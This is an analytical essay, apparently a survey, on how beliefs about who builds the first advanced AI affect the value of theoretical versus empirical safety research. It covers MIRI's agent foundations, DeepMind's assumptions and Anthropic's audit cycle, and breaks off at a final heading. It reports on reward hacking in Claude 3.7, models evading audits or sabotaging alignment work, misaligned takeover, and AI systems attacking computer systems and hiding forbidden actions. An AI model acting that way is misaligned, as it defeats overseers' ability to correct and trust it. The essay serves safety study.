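# How assumptions about who builds the first advanced AI shape which safety research looks valuable

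## Safety research, its possible users, and how the two are connected

AI safety research is technical work meant to stop advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of the people who do it will not decide how those systems are built. A method therefore lowers risk only if researchers finish it in time, it works on the system in question, and whoever builds that system adopts it. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, described his job similarly in a 2023 talk, *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, as technical research that helps AI developers make the best of the situation they face.

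The first advanced AI is the first AI system able to do most research and strategic work at least as well as top human experts. Its builder is the company, government or group that develops it. Most of the field studies the danger of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), counts only cases where the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and treats accidents and deliberate misuse by people as separate problems.

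### The research

Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys the field each year, sorts the work by method in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. Some researchers change or test a model's behaviour from outside, some study its internal workings, some design systems meant to be safe by construction, and others write evaluations, develop theory or study how many AI systems behave together. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the survey gives only a rough sense of each area's size. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models' outputs through training, which most of the industry funds. Official bodies tend to sort research by purpose instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, starts with assessing risk and then covers specifying, building and verifying systems.

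A coarser division is enough for the question of who builds the first advanced AI. Empirical safety work consists of experiments on existing AI models to find, measure or reduce dangerous behaviour. Anthropic, for example, describes a procedure in which staff audit a model with many methods in parallel during its development. If they see warning signs, they look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. This kind of work requires a model to audit but no general account of what a mind is.

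Foundational theory is mathematical or conceptual work on reasoning, agency and goals that is not tied to one kind of AI system. Its best-known programme is agent foundations, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The border with empirical work is blurry. Arb Research counts some attempts to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave as theory, although they depend on one kind of system.

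Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off between approaches that could offer more robust and general guarantees but might not be ready in time, and rough, ad hoc approaches that would be ready sooner.

### The builders

Safety researchers would most like the builder to be a careful company with a lead, meaning the distance, in time or capability, between the front-runner and its nearest rival. Holden Karnofsky, in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, counts "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four main ways to reduce the danger, though he concedes that many of his readers think such projects do net harm. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan for such a company. The plan assumes that the company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leadership will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The draft labels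 this "Plan C", from a scale of scenarios that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt devised. Even under these assumptions, the draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because so little can be done in a few months.

A hurried company has a smaller lead over its competitors, less political will, or both. Political will here means how much a developer or government is willing to give up to reduce risk. A company may lack only one of these. It might take the danger seriously but have no time to act on it, or have a year's lead and use none of it for safety.

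Several rivals may also reach similar capabilities at about the same time, in which case what the best of them does matters less. For this reason, Shah and colleagues set aside a class of "structural" risks, which are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment.

The last possibility is a national project, in which one government leads or controls the development of advanced AI. Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketched six ways the arrival of transformative AI might go well. In one of them, the "Apollo Project", a state takes over the largest programme and gets far enough ahead to invest heavily in long-term safety. They doubt that any state would get that far ahead, and add that one that did might not use its advantage well. They also expect companies to mostly follow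 profit and governments to care more about the balance of international power.

### Multiplying the links

These pieces fit together in a simple model. Take one research programme and one scenario, that is, one kind of builder in one set of circumstances. The value of the programme in that scenario is a product:

chance it is ready in time × chance it fits the system built × chance the builder uses it × risk reduction if used

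The overall value is the sum of the scenarios' results, each weighted by the probability of that scenario. Each chance within a scenario is conditional on the ones before it. The third, for instance, is the chance that the builder uses the method, given that it is finished and suits the system. The last term is the share of misalignment risk that the method removes.

Because the terms multiply, a programme with one very low term has little value even if all the others are high. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies the same reasoning to Google's safety plan, listing eight conditions that must all hold. If each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is only 43%. The essay recommends looking for alternatives at each step, so that the step needs only one of several things to be true.

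Beliefs about the builder enter the product at different places.

A builder's carefulness mostly affects how likely it is to use a safety method. A careful builder will accept a method that slows its work or weakens its product, but a careless one will use only methods with almost no such drawbacks. The capability, time or money a developer gives up by using a safety method is usually called the safety tax (or alignment tax). Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, treats lowering this tax as a main purpose of research. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue that if most developers care a great deal about profit and a little about alignment, a smaller tax means wider adoption. The tax could even be negative, if better-aligned systems also perform better.

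Racing shortens the time available for safety research and reduces the extra time and resources a builder can devote to using safer methods. A company with a nine-month lead can use some of it on a slow method, but a two-week lead is too short for that, however sincere the company's leadership. The deadline for the research depends on the plan. Under the AI2040 roadmap, much of the work must be done before the handoff, the point at which a developer lets AI systems take over safety research and strategic decisions. After that, racing also affects whether competitors adopt the leader's alignment method. They will probably adopt it if it requires little extra time or resources, but those racing hard will decline a more demanding method even if the leader gives it away. Exportable research, meaning safety work from one organisation that another can adopt with little extra effort, therefore keeps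 some of its value even when its inventors lose the race.

Governments can increase or reduce both the time available for safety research and the use of its results. A state can require a method by law, negotiate a slowdown with its rivals, or start a race. Plans written for companies tend not to specify the government's role. In the discussion of *What's the short timeline plan*, one commenter asked for separate versions that assume different levels of US government involvement.

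How well safety research fits its possible users depends most on paradigm continuity, the assumption that the first advanced AI will be built much as today's leading models are. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, Steven Byrnes observed that people who hope to use AI systems as research assistants mostly expect those systems to be better large language models, trained in a similar way. If that expectation is wrong, experiments on language models lose much of their value, while theory that doesn't depend on such models loses less.

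Shah and colleagues combine several of these beliefs in their research agenda. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly at any time, and they focus on ones that fit easily into how companies train models now. They limit themselves to capabilities that foundation models (large general-purpose models) acquire through gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. They also assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power grow gradually, which would let them test each method on one generation of models before relying on it for the next. This last assumption is separate from paradigm continuity, because smooth progress could still lead to a different kind of system.

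### An invented example

The numbers below are invented, only to show the arithmetic. The example has two research programmes, foundational theory and empirical work, and two scenarios, one with a careful builder in no hurry and one with a hurried builder.

| Programme and builder | Ready in time | Fits the system | Builder uses it | Risk reduction if used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.135 |
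| Theory, hurried | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0036 |
| Empirical, careful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.085 |
| Empirical, hurried | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.036 |

The example assumes that theory would remove 60% of the danger if a builder used it, against 10 to 15% for empirical work. But the value of theory falls by a factor of more than 37 from the careful builder to the hurried one. Time accounts for a factor of 5, use for 4.5, and fit for the rest. The value of empirical work falls by a factor of about 2.4. Its fit improves slightly, because the example assumes that a hurried builder will stick with the methods it already has.

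Let *p* be the probability that the builder is the careful one. Theory is then worth 0.135*p* + 0.0036(1 − *p*), and empirical work is worth 0.085*p* + 0.036(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is about 0.39, and theory is worth more when *p* is higher. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore back different programmes if one thinks a careful builder is 30% likely and the other thinks 50%.

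The threshold is sensitive to these estimates, however. Someone who doubts paradigm continuity might halve the fit of empirical work in both scenarios, which would lower the threshold from 39% to about 13%. If the chance that theory is ready for the careful builder is 0.3 rather than 0.5, theory is worth 0.081 in that scenario, less than empirical work, and doesn't come out ahead at any value of *p*. The calculation also assumes that the danger is equally great under both builders, which is hard to believe. If a hurried builder is twice as dangerous, its scenario should count double, and theory comes out ahead only when *p* exceeds about 56%.

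The values of different programmes also cannot simply be added together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the observation that every alignment technique fails under some conditions, and examines whether different techniques fail under the same ones. If two techniques do, the second adds little protection to the first. The product also gives the value of a whole programme, whereas a funder choosing whom to pay next needs to know how much one more researcher would raise each term. That may be very little in a crowded programme, however valuable the programme is as a whole.

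### Five success stories

In a 2019 comparison, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing writer on AI risk, noticed that researchers who said they wanted "safe and efficient AIs" often had different things in mind. Dai proposed asking each of them for a "success story", a scenario in which their line of research contributes to a good outcome, and described five such stories.

In the Sovereign Singleton story, an autonomous, superhumanly intelligent AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values. A Pivotal Tool carries out one limited but decisive act and then waits for instructions. In the discussion that followed, the standard example was preventing anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence. A Corrigible Contender acts on the short-term preferences of some person or group and remains competitive with comparable AI systems that serve others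 or nobody. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver story, the great powers have agreed to limit AI development, and fairly safe, limited systems cure diseases while researchers take their time over the harder problem. Finally, a project that is slightly ahead might use AI as a Research Assistant to widen its lead, making one of the other stories possible.

Dai rated the stories on seven dimensions, and four of them bear on the builder.

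| Success story | Capability advantage needed | Tolerates a safety tax | Assumes strong global coordination | Difficulty of the safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Yes | No | Very high |
| Pivotal Tool | High | Yes | No | Medium |
| Corrigible Contender | None | No | No | High |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | None | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Research Assistant | Low | Some | No | Low |

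The safety tax column follows almost directly from the two beside it. A project can give up capability for safety if it is far ahead, or if an agreement holds its rivals back. The Singleton and the Pivotal Tool rely on being ahead, and the Quality-of-Life Improver relies on an agreement. The Research Assistant has a small lead, so it can give up a little capability. The Corrigible Contender has neither a lead nor an agreement, so it can give up none. It is also the story that best matches a world of several rivals, and Dai rated its safety problem as hard. Anyone who expects that world has to look for methods that solve a hard problem without reducing performance, which is a much narrower target than a researcher who expects a careful front-runner has.

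The ratings were Dai's subjective estimates, and readers contested some of them. One row rated how much each story relies on the humans involved being wise and well-intentioned, and Dai had marked the Pivotal Tool "high". A critic thought it should be "low", having pictured highly competent and safety-conscious people in charge of the tool. The reply was that the critic had confused how much a story depends on good people with how likely good people are to be involved. The critic had assumed a careful builder without noticing, which is easy to do with any plan of this kind.

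A more basic objection was that the exercise was premature. One commenter held that the field was still working out the basics, so most technical work could contribute to most of the scenarios, and work that helped only some of them was rare. In terms of the product, the claim is that a programme's value differs little between scenarios. If so, researchers can choose what to work on without first settling who the builder will be. Another participant partly agreed but pointed to research on safe oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), which made sense mainly as preparation for a Pivotal Tool. The objection was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Much of today's work develops specific methods for specific models, and the more specific a method is, the more its value depends on who will use it and on which models.

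Dai has since argued that a safety research programme can help or do harm depending on the builder's character. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, an essay from November 2025, separates safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand from those they cannot. If leaders hold back a system until the visible problems are solved, solving those problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest. On this argument, work on visible problems may be worth nothing or do harm, and researchers would do better to make the obscure problems visible. Dai records one counterargument, from Christiano, that the visible problems may be stepping stones to the obscure ones.

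Commenters disputed the premise that leaders would delay a launch over visible safety problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If the sceptics are right, Dai's worry mostly doesn't apply, since solving a visible problem can't hasten a launch that nobody was delaying. Researchers who expect a careful builder, one who would wait, have more reason to reconsider which problems they solve first.

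## The case for foundational theory first

MIRI built its research agenda around the question of what it would mean for a machine to reason and decide well, which it thought designers should answer before they build anything very powerful. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that designing an aligned system smarter than humans takes more theoretical knowledge than designing a misaligned one. Ordinary AI research might therefore unintentionally produce a misaligned system first.

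Dewey (2017), a sceptic, gives one of the clearest short versions of the argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He reconstructed it from many conversations, although he put the chance that the work would be very helpful at only about 10%. The argument is that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and that beyond some level of capability people may be unable to correct it. Designers who lack a satisfactory account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one is likely to be catastrophic, so they need that account before they build the system. The argument doesn't depend on AI going wrong in a particular way, and understanding is supposed to protect even against failures that nobody has thought of.

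Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, has compared early design mistakes in AI with null-terminated strings in the programming language C. In the early 1970s the designers of C had to decide how programs would find the end of a piece of text. They could have stored the text's length next to its address, but they chose to put a special character, NUL, at the end. Programs that handle text this way can easily run past the memory set aside for it, and attackers have exploited such overruns for decades. A writer in Communications of the ACM who looked for an expensive mistake in computing could find no better candidate. By the time the problem was clear, a vast amount of software depended on the convention.

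MIRI feared an AI system that would resist the kind of patching that programmers could still do on C. But the analogy is better evidence that early choices are hard to undo than that theory would prevent bad ones, because the designers of C had a good alternative available and failed to foresee the problems their choice would cause.

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that much of the work could wait until there are real systems to study, or be left to those systems, provided that people could trust the results. But some tasks are dangerous to delegate. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers cannot safely design the safeguard against deception. People also need some theory to know what to ask for. Without probability theory, for example, someone could only ask a machine for "good ways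 to revise how confident you are", rather than for better approximations to ideal reasoning under uncertainty, and would struggle to judge the answer.

### Four problems about reasoning

Soares and Fallenstein compared their theoretical work to the theory of computer chess, and did not expect it to produce a working design directly. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that whole tree, but programmers could use the idea to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent for general intelligence, and divided its work on highly reliable agents into four topics.

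In this programme, epistemology concerns how a machine should learn about a world that contains it. The standard idealised learner, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, stands outside its environment, receives one bit at a time and predicts the next. A real machine is part of its environment. In an experiment that Soares and Fallenstein cite, a search algorithm was used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The circuit it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts of the board that seemed relevant.

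Decision theory is the study of how to choose the best available action. Suppose a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then gains a point whatever the copy does, so both programs defect and get 1. But because the two run the same code, they must make the same move. The only possible results are 2 each or 1 each, so cooperating is better. It is much harder to say what the program should do if its opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or makes the same move only 98% of the time. A general answer needs a rule for working out how other algorithms would behave if this deterministic program took an action it will not in fact take. Soares and Fallenstein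 knew of no satisfactory rule.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Suppose a box contains an elaborate machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe a person who does not know which machine is in the box, but not one who knows exactly how the machine works and still cannot calculate where the ball will come out. This is because the theory assumes that reasoners see every consequence of their beliefs at once, which real reasoners almost never do.

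Another problem is reasoning about more capable agents, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot check everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. This argument fails in formal logic because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on such a system therefore cannot use it to prove that a successor relying on the same system is sound.

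### What the case assumes about the builder

Supporters of this research have sometimes disagreed about its purpose. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments that people had conflated. The most modest is that the work produces some useful understanding, whether or not it matters more than other research. The "deconfusion" argument is that people cannot align advanced AI while they remain deeply confused about agency, though resolving that confusion may not require a precise theory. The two most ambitious arguments do require one. In the first, the theory must be good enough to build a trustworthy agent from the ground up. In the second, it must be good enough to predict the behavior of any agent, including one whose inner workings nobody understands.

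Rice and Manheim express the difference between building from the ground up and prediction in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict AI system x well enough. Building from the ground up requires only that P(x) is true for at least one advanced system, while prediction requires that it is true for all of them.

Safety requires something between the two, which is that P is true of the system the builder actually builds. A theory of one well-understood design achieves this only if the builder is willing to use that design. If the builder has already committed to large neural networks, the theorists need either results about large neural networks or a far harder theory that covers every system. The ground-up argument therefore assumes that the builder hasn't yet settled on a design. Other mathematical safety research doesn't need this assumption. The Alignment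 Research Center (ARC), for example, takes the neural network as given and looks for ways to describe the algorithms inside a model as it trains, so that developers can flag deception and train against it.

The builder also has to wait for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein, writing when smarter-than-human AI still looked decades away, wanted a formal understanding "well in advance of making design decisions". The builder must accept a high safety tax too. Soares and Fallenstein thought flawed methods of reasoning might be good enough to produce superhuman intelligence, in which case a rival that skips the theory can get there sooner. A typical competitive company will not wait, keep its design open or accept such a tax, but MIRI's plan needed only one exceptional project that would.

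### One decisive act

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a 2008 passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued that the future might depend mainly on the character of the first mind to reach some key threshold of intelligence. If that is right, one careful project is enough, as long as it comes first.

MIRI's idea of what that project should build became less ambitious over time. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), Wei Dai wrote that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would act on humanity's values in general and towards a limited one that would perform a "pivotal act". This act would end the period in which somebody could destroy the world by building a misaligned superintelligence. The limited AI is the Pivotal Tool in Dai's success stories.

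Yudkowsky's rule was to choose the act that required the least dangerous thinking from the AI. This is the act that the AI can carry out with the most limited abilities, even if others look less risky in the ordinary sense. Such an AI might plan within one field at a time and search for strategies across all fields only rarely, with its programmers' permission. The rule also reduces how much theory the project needs. Soares and Fallenstein had already recommended focusing on what was necessary for a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system", and leaving the rest for that system to help with.

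Even a minimal system needs an unusual builder, one with a large enough lead to finish the theory, build the system, check it and act before a less careful rival gets there. Yudkowsky pictured the next AI systems destroying the world about six months after the first. On that timetable, a project that spent an extra year on checks would act too late.

The team must be trustworthy because people who can stop every other AI project in the world could also use that power for other ends. Soares and Fallenstein warned that total control over a superintelligence would create "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions". The team must also be able to tell an aligned system from one that only looks aligned. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that an adequate project needed the right mindset about alignment, which at the time essentially meant "trusting me or Nate Soares". Few people outside MIRI would find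 that reassuring, but it shows how rare he thought suitable builders were.

Dai criticised MIRI for planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and "potentially just 1 philosopher". Other participants doubted that MIRI still had this plan by 2016. Dai cited an earlier plan that MIRI had not clearly retracted, and a former employee's report that MIRI was later recruiting for a serious push towards advanced AI. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and a team that never finished the theory would never get to the dangerous part. That is a fair defence of MIRI's own project, but it doesn't justify recommending the same plan to others. When a MIRI staff member recommended that frontier groups aim for a pivotal act, one reader objected that such acts require very good judgement, which people advancing AI capabilities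 have generally not shown.

### From theory to a halt

MIRI itself moved away from theory in stages. Agent foundations was its main focus from 2013 until 2017, when it shifted to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. His judgement did not cover agent foundations, where the team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it. For the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and wrote up its reasons for pessimism. One staff member explained that MIRI had no plan of its own for solving alignment and was trying to get money to any neglected idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope".

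MIRI set out its new plan in a January 2024 strategy update, which ranked policy and public communication above research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they would not, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and suggested that world-destroying AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence. The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other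 plan it knew of.

MIRI still held that a builder needs theory, but it no longer expected any builder to have that theory in time. It attributed its pessimism mainly to how little humanity knew about aligning smarter-than-human systems, and it proposed a halt until that knowledge had "drastically changed".

Anyone who holds both beliefs has good reason to work on the builder's circumstances before the theory. In the invented figures used earlier, theory was worth 0.135 with a careful, unhurried builder and 0.0036 with a hurried one. Doubling the chance that theory is ready for the hurried builder adds only another 0.0036. A campaign with a 3% chance of turning the hurried scenario into the careful one adds slightly more, about 0.0039. A halt would give theorists time, and it might also reopen the choice of design, which the success of language models had begun to settle.

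This reasoning also assumes that no faster kind of research would be enough. One commenter on the update, who shared much of MIRI's outlook, said he would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Lisa Thiergart, also on MIRI's staff, disagreed in a note to the update. She thought that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years.

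### The defence of mathematical work

David Manheim defended mathematical safety research in 2023, after Yudkowsky had concluded that there was too little time for it. Manheim's main reply was that this conclusion assumes policy will fail. If governments slow AI down, or if progress is slower than expected, the theory may be ready in time. He also thought approximate methods and human supervision might keep systems of roughly human ability in check for a decade or two, but he did not expect them to control much more capable successors. On this argument, theory that comes too late for the first advanced AI could still be useful for those successors.

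Manheim granted that agent foundations was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and that neglecting more urgent work for it would be foolish. But he thought the two compete less than people suppose, because work on the safety of language models was no longer badly short of money, and many mathematicians would not make equally good machine-learning researchers. Theory had also identified, years in advance, problems that experimenters were now investigating. Another defence, quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, treats research as a portfolio in which MIRI's work is worth having, even if its assumptions are controversial, because no other group is exploring the same combination of assumptions.

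Manheim also considered the work low-risk because it was among the safety research least likely to advance AI capabilities. This is less certain, since Soares and Fallenstein conceded that progress on their topics could make it easier to design intelligent systems in general. A reader sympathetic to Manheim reported having kept several ideas private for over a year for that reason.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update questioned its pessimism about timing, estimating that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack, many of them starting from similar concepts. The commenter also pointed to physicists' search for the ether, which lasted decades before Einstein made the concept unnecessary. An outsider would have seen little sign that an answer was near. The point about numbers is a good one, since so few attempts cannot show that a problem is hopeless. Historical examples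 are weaker evidence, because people remember the breakthroughs and forget the fields that stayed stuck.

Ngo was dismissive of agent foundations for his first five years in AI safety, but by 2026 he was working on it. He called it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific insight, and the only one he would promote without reservation. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, the next essay in the series, he wrote that events had vindicated those who expected advanced AI to come from known techniques. He argued that MIRI and its critics had both valued an understanding of intelligence mainly for building an aligned system from scratch, and that researchers could instead use it to align the neural networks that companies are going to build anyway. This version of the programme no longer depends on a builder who has yet to choose a design, but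 its results have to apply to systems that the theorists did not choose.

Some people who know the work well are skeptical. One early contributor, whose result underlies a well-known paper on programs that cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, told Ngo that agent foundations has little connection to the AI now being developed and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter thought intelligence was too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that motion and life had also seemed too complicated before Newton and Darwin.

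A third commenter pointed out that the steam engine came more than a century before thermodynamics, and that early engines gave scientists something to measure. Someone replied with a correction, noting that James Watt's improved engine drew on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat, though Black was an experimenter rather than a theorist in the modern sense. If the science of AI develops in the same way, theorists will make the most progress when they have working systems to study. That fits Ngo's version of agent foundations better than the 2014 plan, in which theory was to come before design.

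## The case for empirical work on current models

In 2016, when MIRI still hoped to have a theory of reasoning before anyone designed a powerful system, Paul Christiano argued for starting with existing techniques. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour and be built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that somebody would build one, and that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

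One reason to do this work was that researchers could start at once. The alignment proposals of the time depended little on unknown details such as a system's architecture, and having to guess those details would slow research by only a limited amount. If researchers work only on the most likely design, and it has a 25% chance of being right, knowing the design in advance would have sped them up by at most a factor of four. Christiano also thought that advanced AI was more likely to be prosaic if it came early, and that extra research mattered most in that case. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later.

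Some MIRI researchers believed that aligning a prosaic system was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that nobody had a rigorous argument for this, and that strong evidence for it would be valuable, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, success for MIRI meant guaranteeing that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built them.

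This argument was about which system to study, and in 2016 it did not yet lead to many experiments. Christiano admitted that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew what experiments to run on the most appealing proposals. By 2025 the leading companies had models that their staff could question, retrain and inspect, and had built their safety agendas around this work.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

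Shah and colleagues state five assumptions about how AI will develop, and say what each implies for their research.

They first assume that the current paradigm will continue. They define it more broadly than language models, to include growing amounts of computation and data, the use of learning and search to turn these into abilities, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. They expect it to last because it has a strong record, faces no obviously insurmountable barrier in the near future and has no rival with comparable results. Since systems of this kind learn from feedback, the assumption favours research on how to judge whether an AI's action was good. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the research becomes less relevant, as does the danger. They accept that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if a different paradigm takes over.

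They also assume that AI will keep improving past the human level, since they know of no principled reason for a ceiling. Machines already surpass people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, and AI systems are becoming more general. Human supervisors therefore cannot be the only check. The main response is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

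They call the timing highly uncertain but assume that powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030. This assumption favours methods that developers can add quickly and moves slower research out of the main programme. They consider agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods worth investing in as longer-term bets, but think a frontier company should mainly pursue methods it could use at any time.

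Shah and colleagues think, based on economic growth models, that progress could accelerate because AI systems that automate research would help to build better AI systems. People would then have little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so AI would have to do more of the safety research. OpenAI made automated alignment research its central aim in 2022, whereas Shah and colleagues treat automation only as a way to speed up the work.

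Finally, they assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while inputs grow gradually, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. They argue for this from base rates and from the record of AI so far, which does not look discontinuous. The assumption supports tests on successive models and also lets them put off dangers that depend on abilities not yet in sight. They set aside superintelligence for this reason, along with "goal drift", in which a model's aims change because of what it learns while running. Models in 2025 seemed far worse than people at that kind of learning.

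Under the plan, developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and restricted access to limit the damage if they have failed. AI systems can safely take over the job of aligning their successors only if the first step succeeds. An aligned model will try its best at that job, but a misaligned one may not, even when monitored and restricted, and developers would find sabotage hard to detect in research that nobody has done before.

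### Anthropic's scenarios and its "bumpers"

Anthropic organises its research around a range of scenarios for how hard alignment turns out to be, described in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are nearly sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control systems much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop anyone from building them.

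Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is mainly a plan for the intermediate scenarios. Its core is a cycle of auditing a model, rewinding part of its training and trying again. It assumes that ordinary training could produce a misaligned system, but that existing methods can produce an aligned one, at least under ideal circumstances. It also assumes that some known technique would probably expose a dangerously misaligned system before it did irreparable harm, and that theory will not be ready soon enough to predict whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed.

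Anthropic would prefer to have that theory. But regulation is thin, competition is strong and the benefits of using early systems are large, so the essay concludes that developers cannot count on being able to wait. It gives one limited example of the cycle from real development. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored, on coding tasks. Changes to training partly fixed this.

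A model that passes its audits deserves less trust if many earlier attempts failed, because a long run of failures suggests that misalignment is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the audits pass every aligned model and 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 99% of attempts do, about half are. The problem is worse if retraining also teaches models to evade the audits. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the proposed safeguards could plausibly repeat the cycle of training and auditing thousands of times without undermining them, but one with only two or three could fail within a handful of attempts.

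The plan is meant for systems about as capable as human experts. Anthropic expects alignment to become harder, and audits easier to evade, with systems that reason much better than people. It hopes to have trustworthy AI researchers working on the problem by then.

### Interpretability on an 18-month horizon

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, used to be the most theoretical part of the companies' empirical research. Anthropic's team mainly wanted to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing what models are thinking.

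Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get. Demand had also grown, because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better than trying to explain it fully, and Anthropic now uses tools that do this in the monitors it runs on its products. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

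Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems it thought had to be solved for advanced AI to go well, and it planned to measure its progress by experiment.

Both teams accepted a narrower kind of understanding so that their work would be ready in time and have a definite user. They may have given up on fuller understanding too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that had made networks look hopelessly tangled. In the last layer of one well-known image model, researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and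 training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. Understanding single neurons is also not yet enough to explain why a model did what it did.

### Who would carry out these plans

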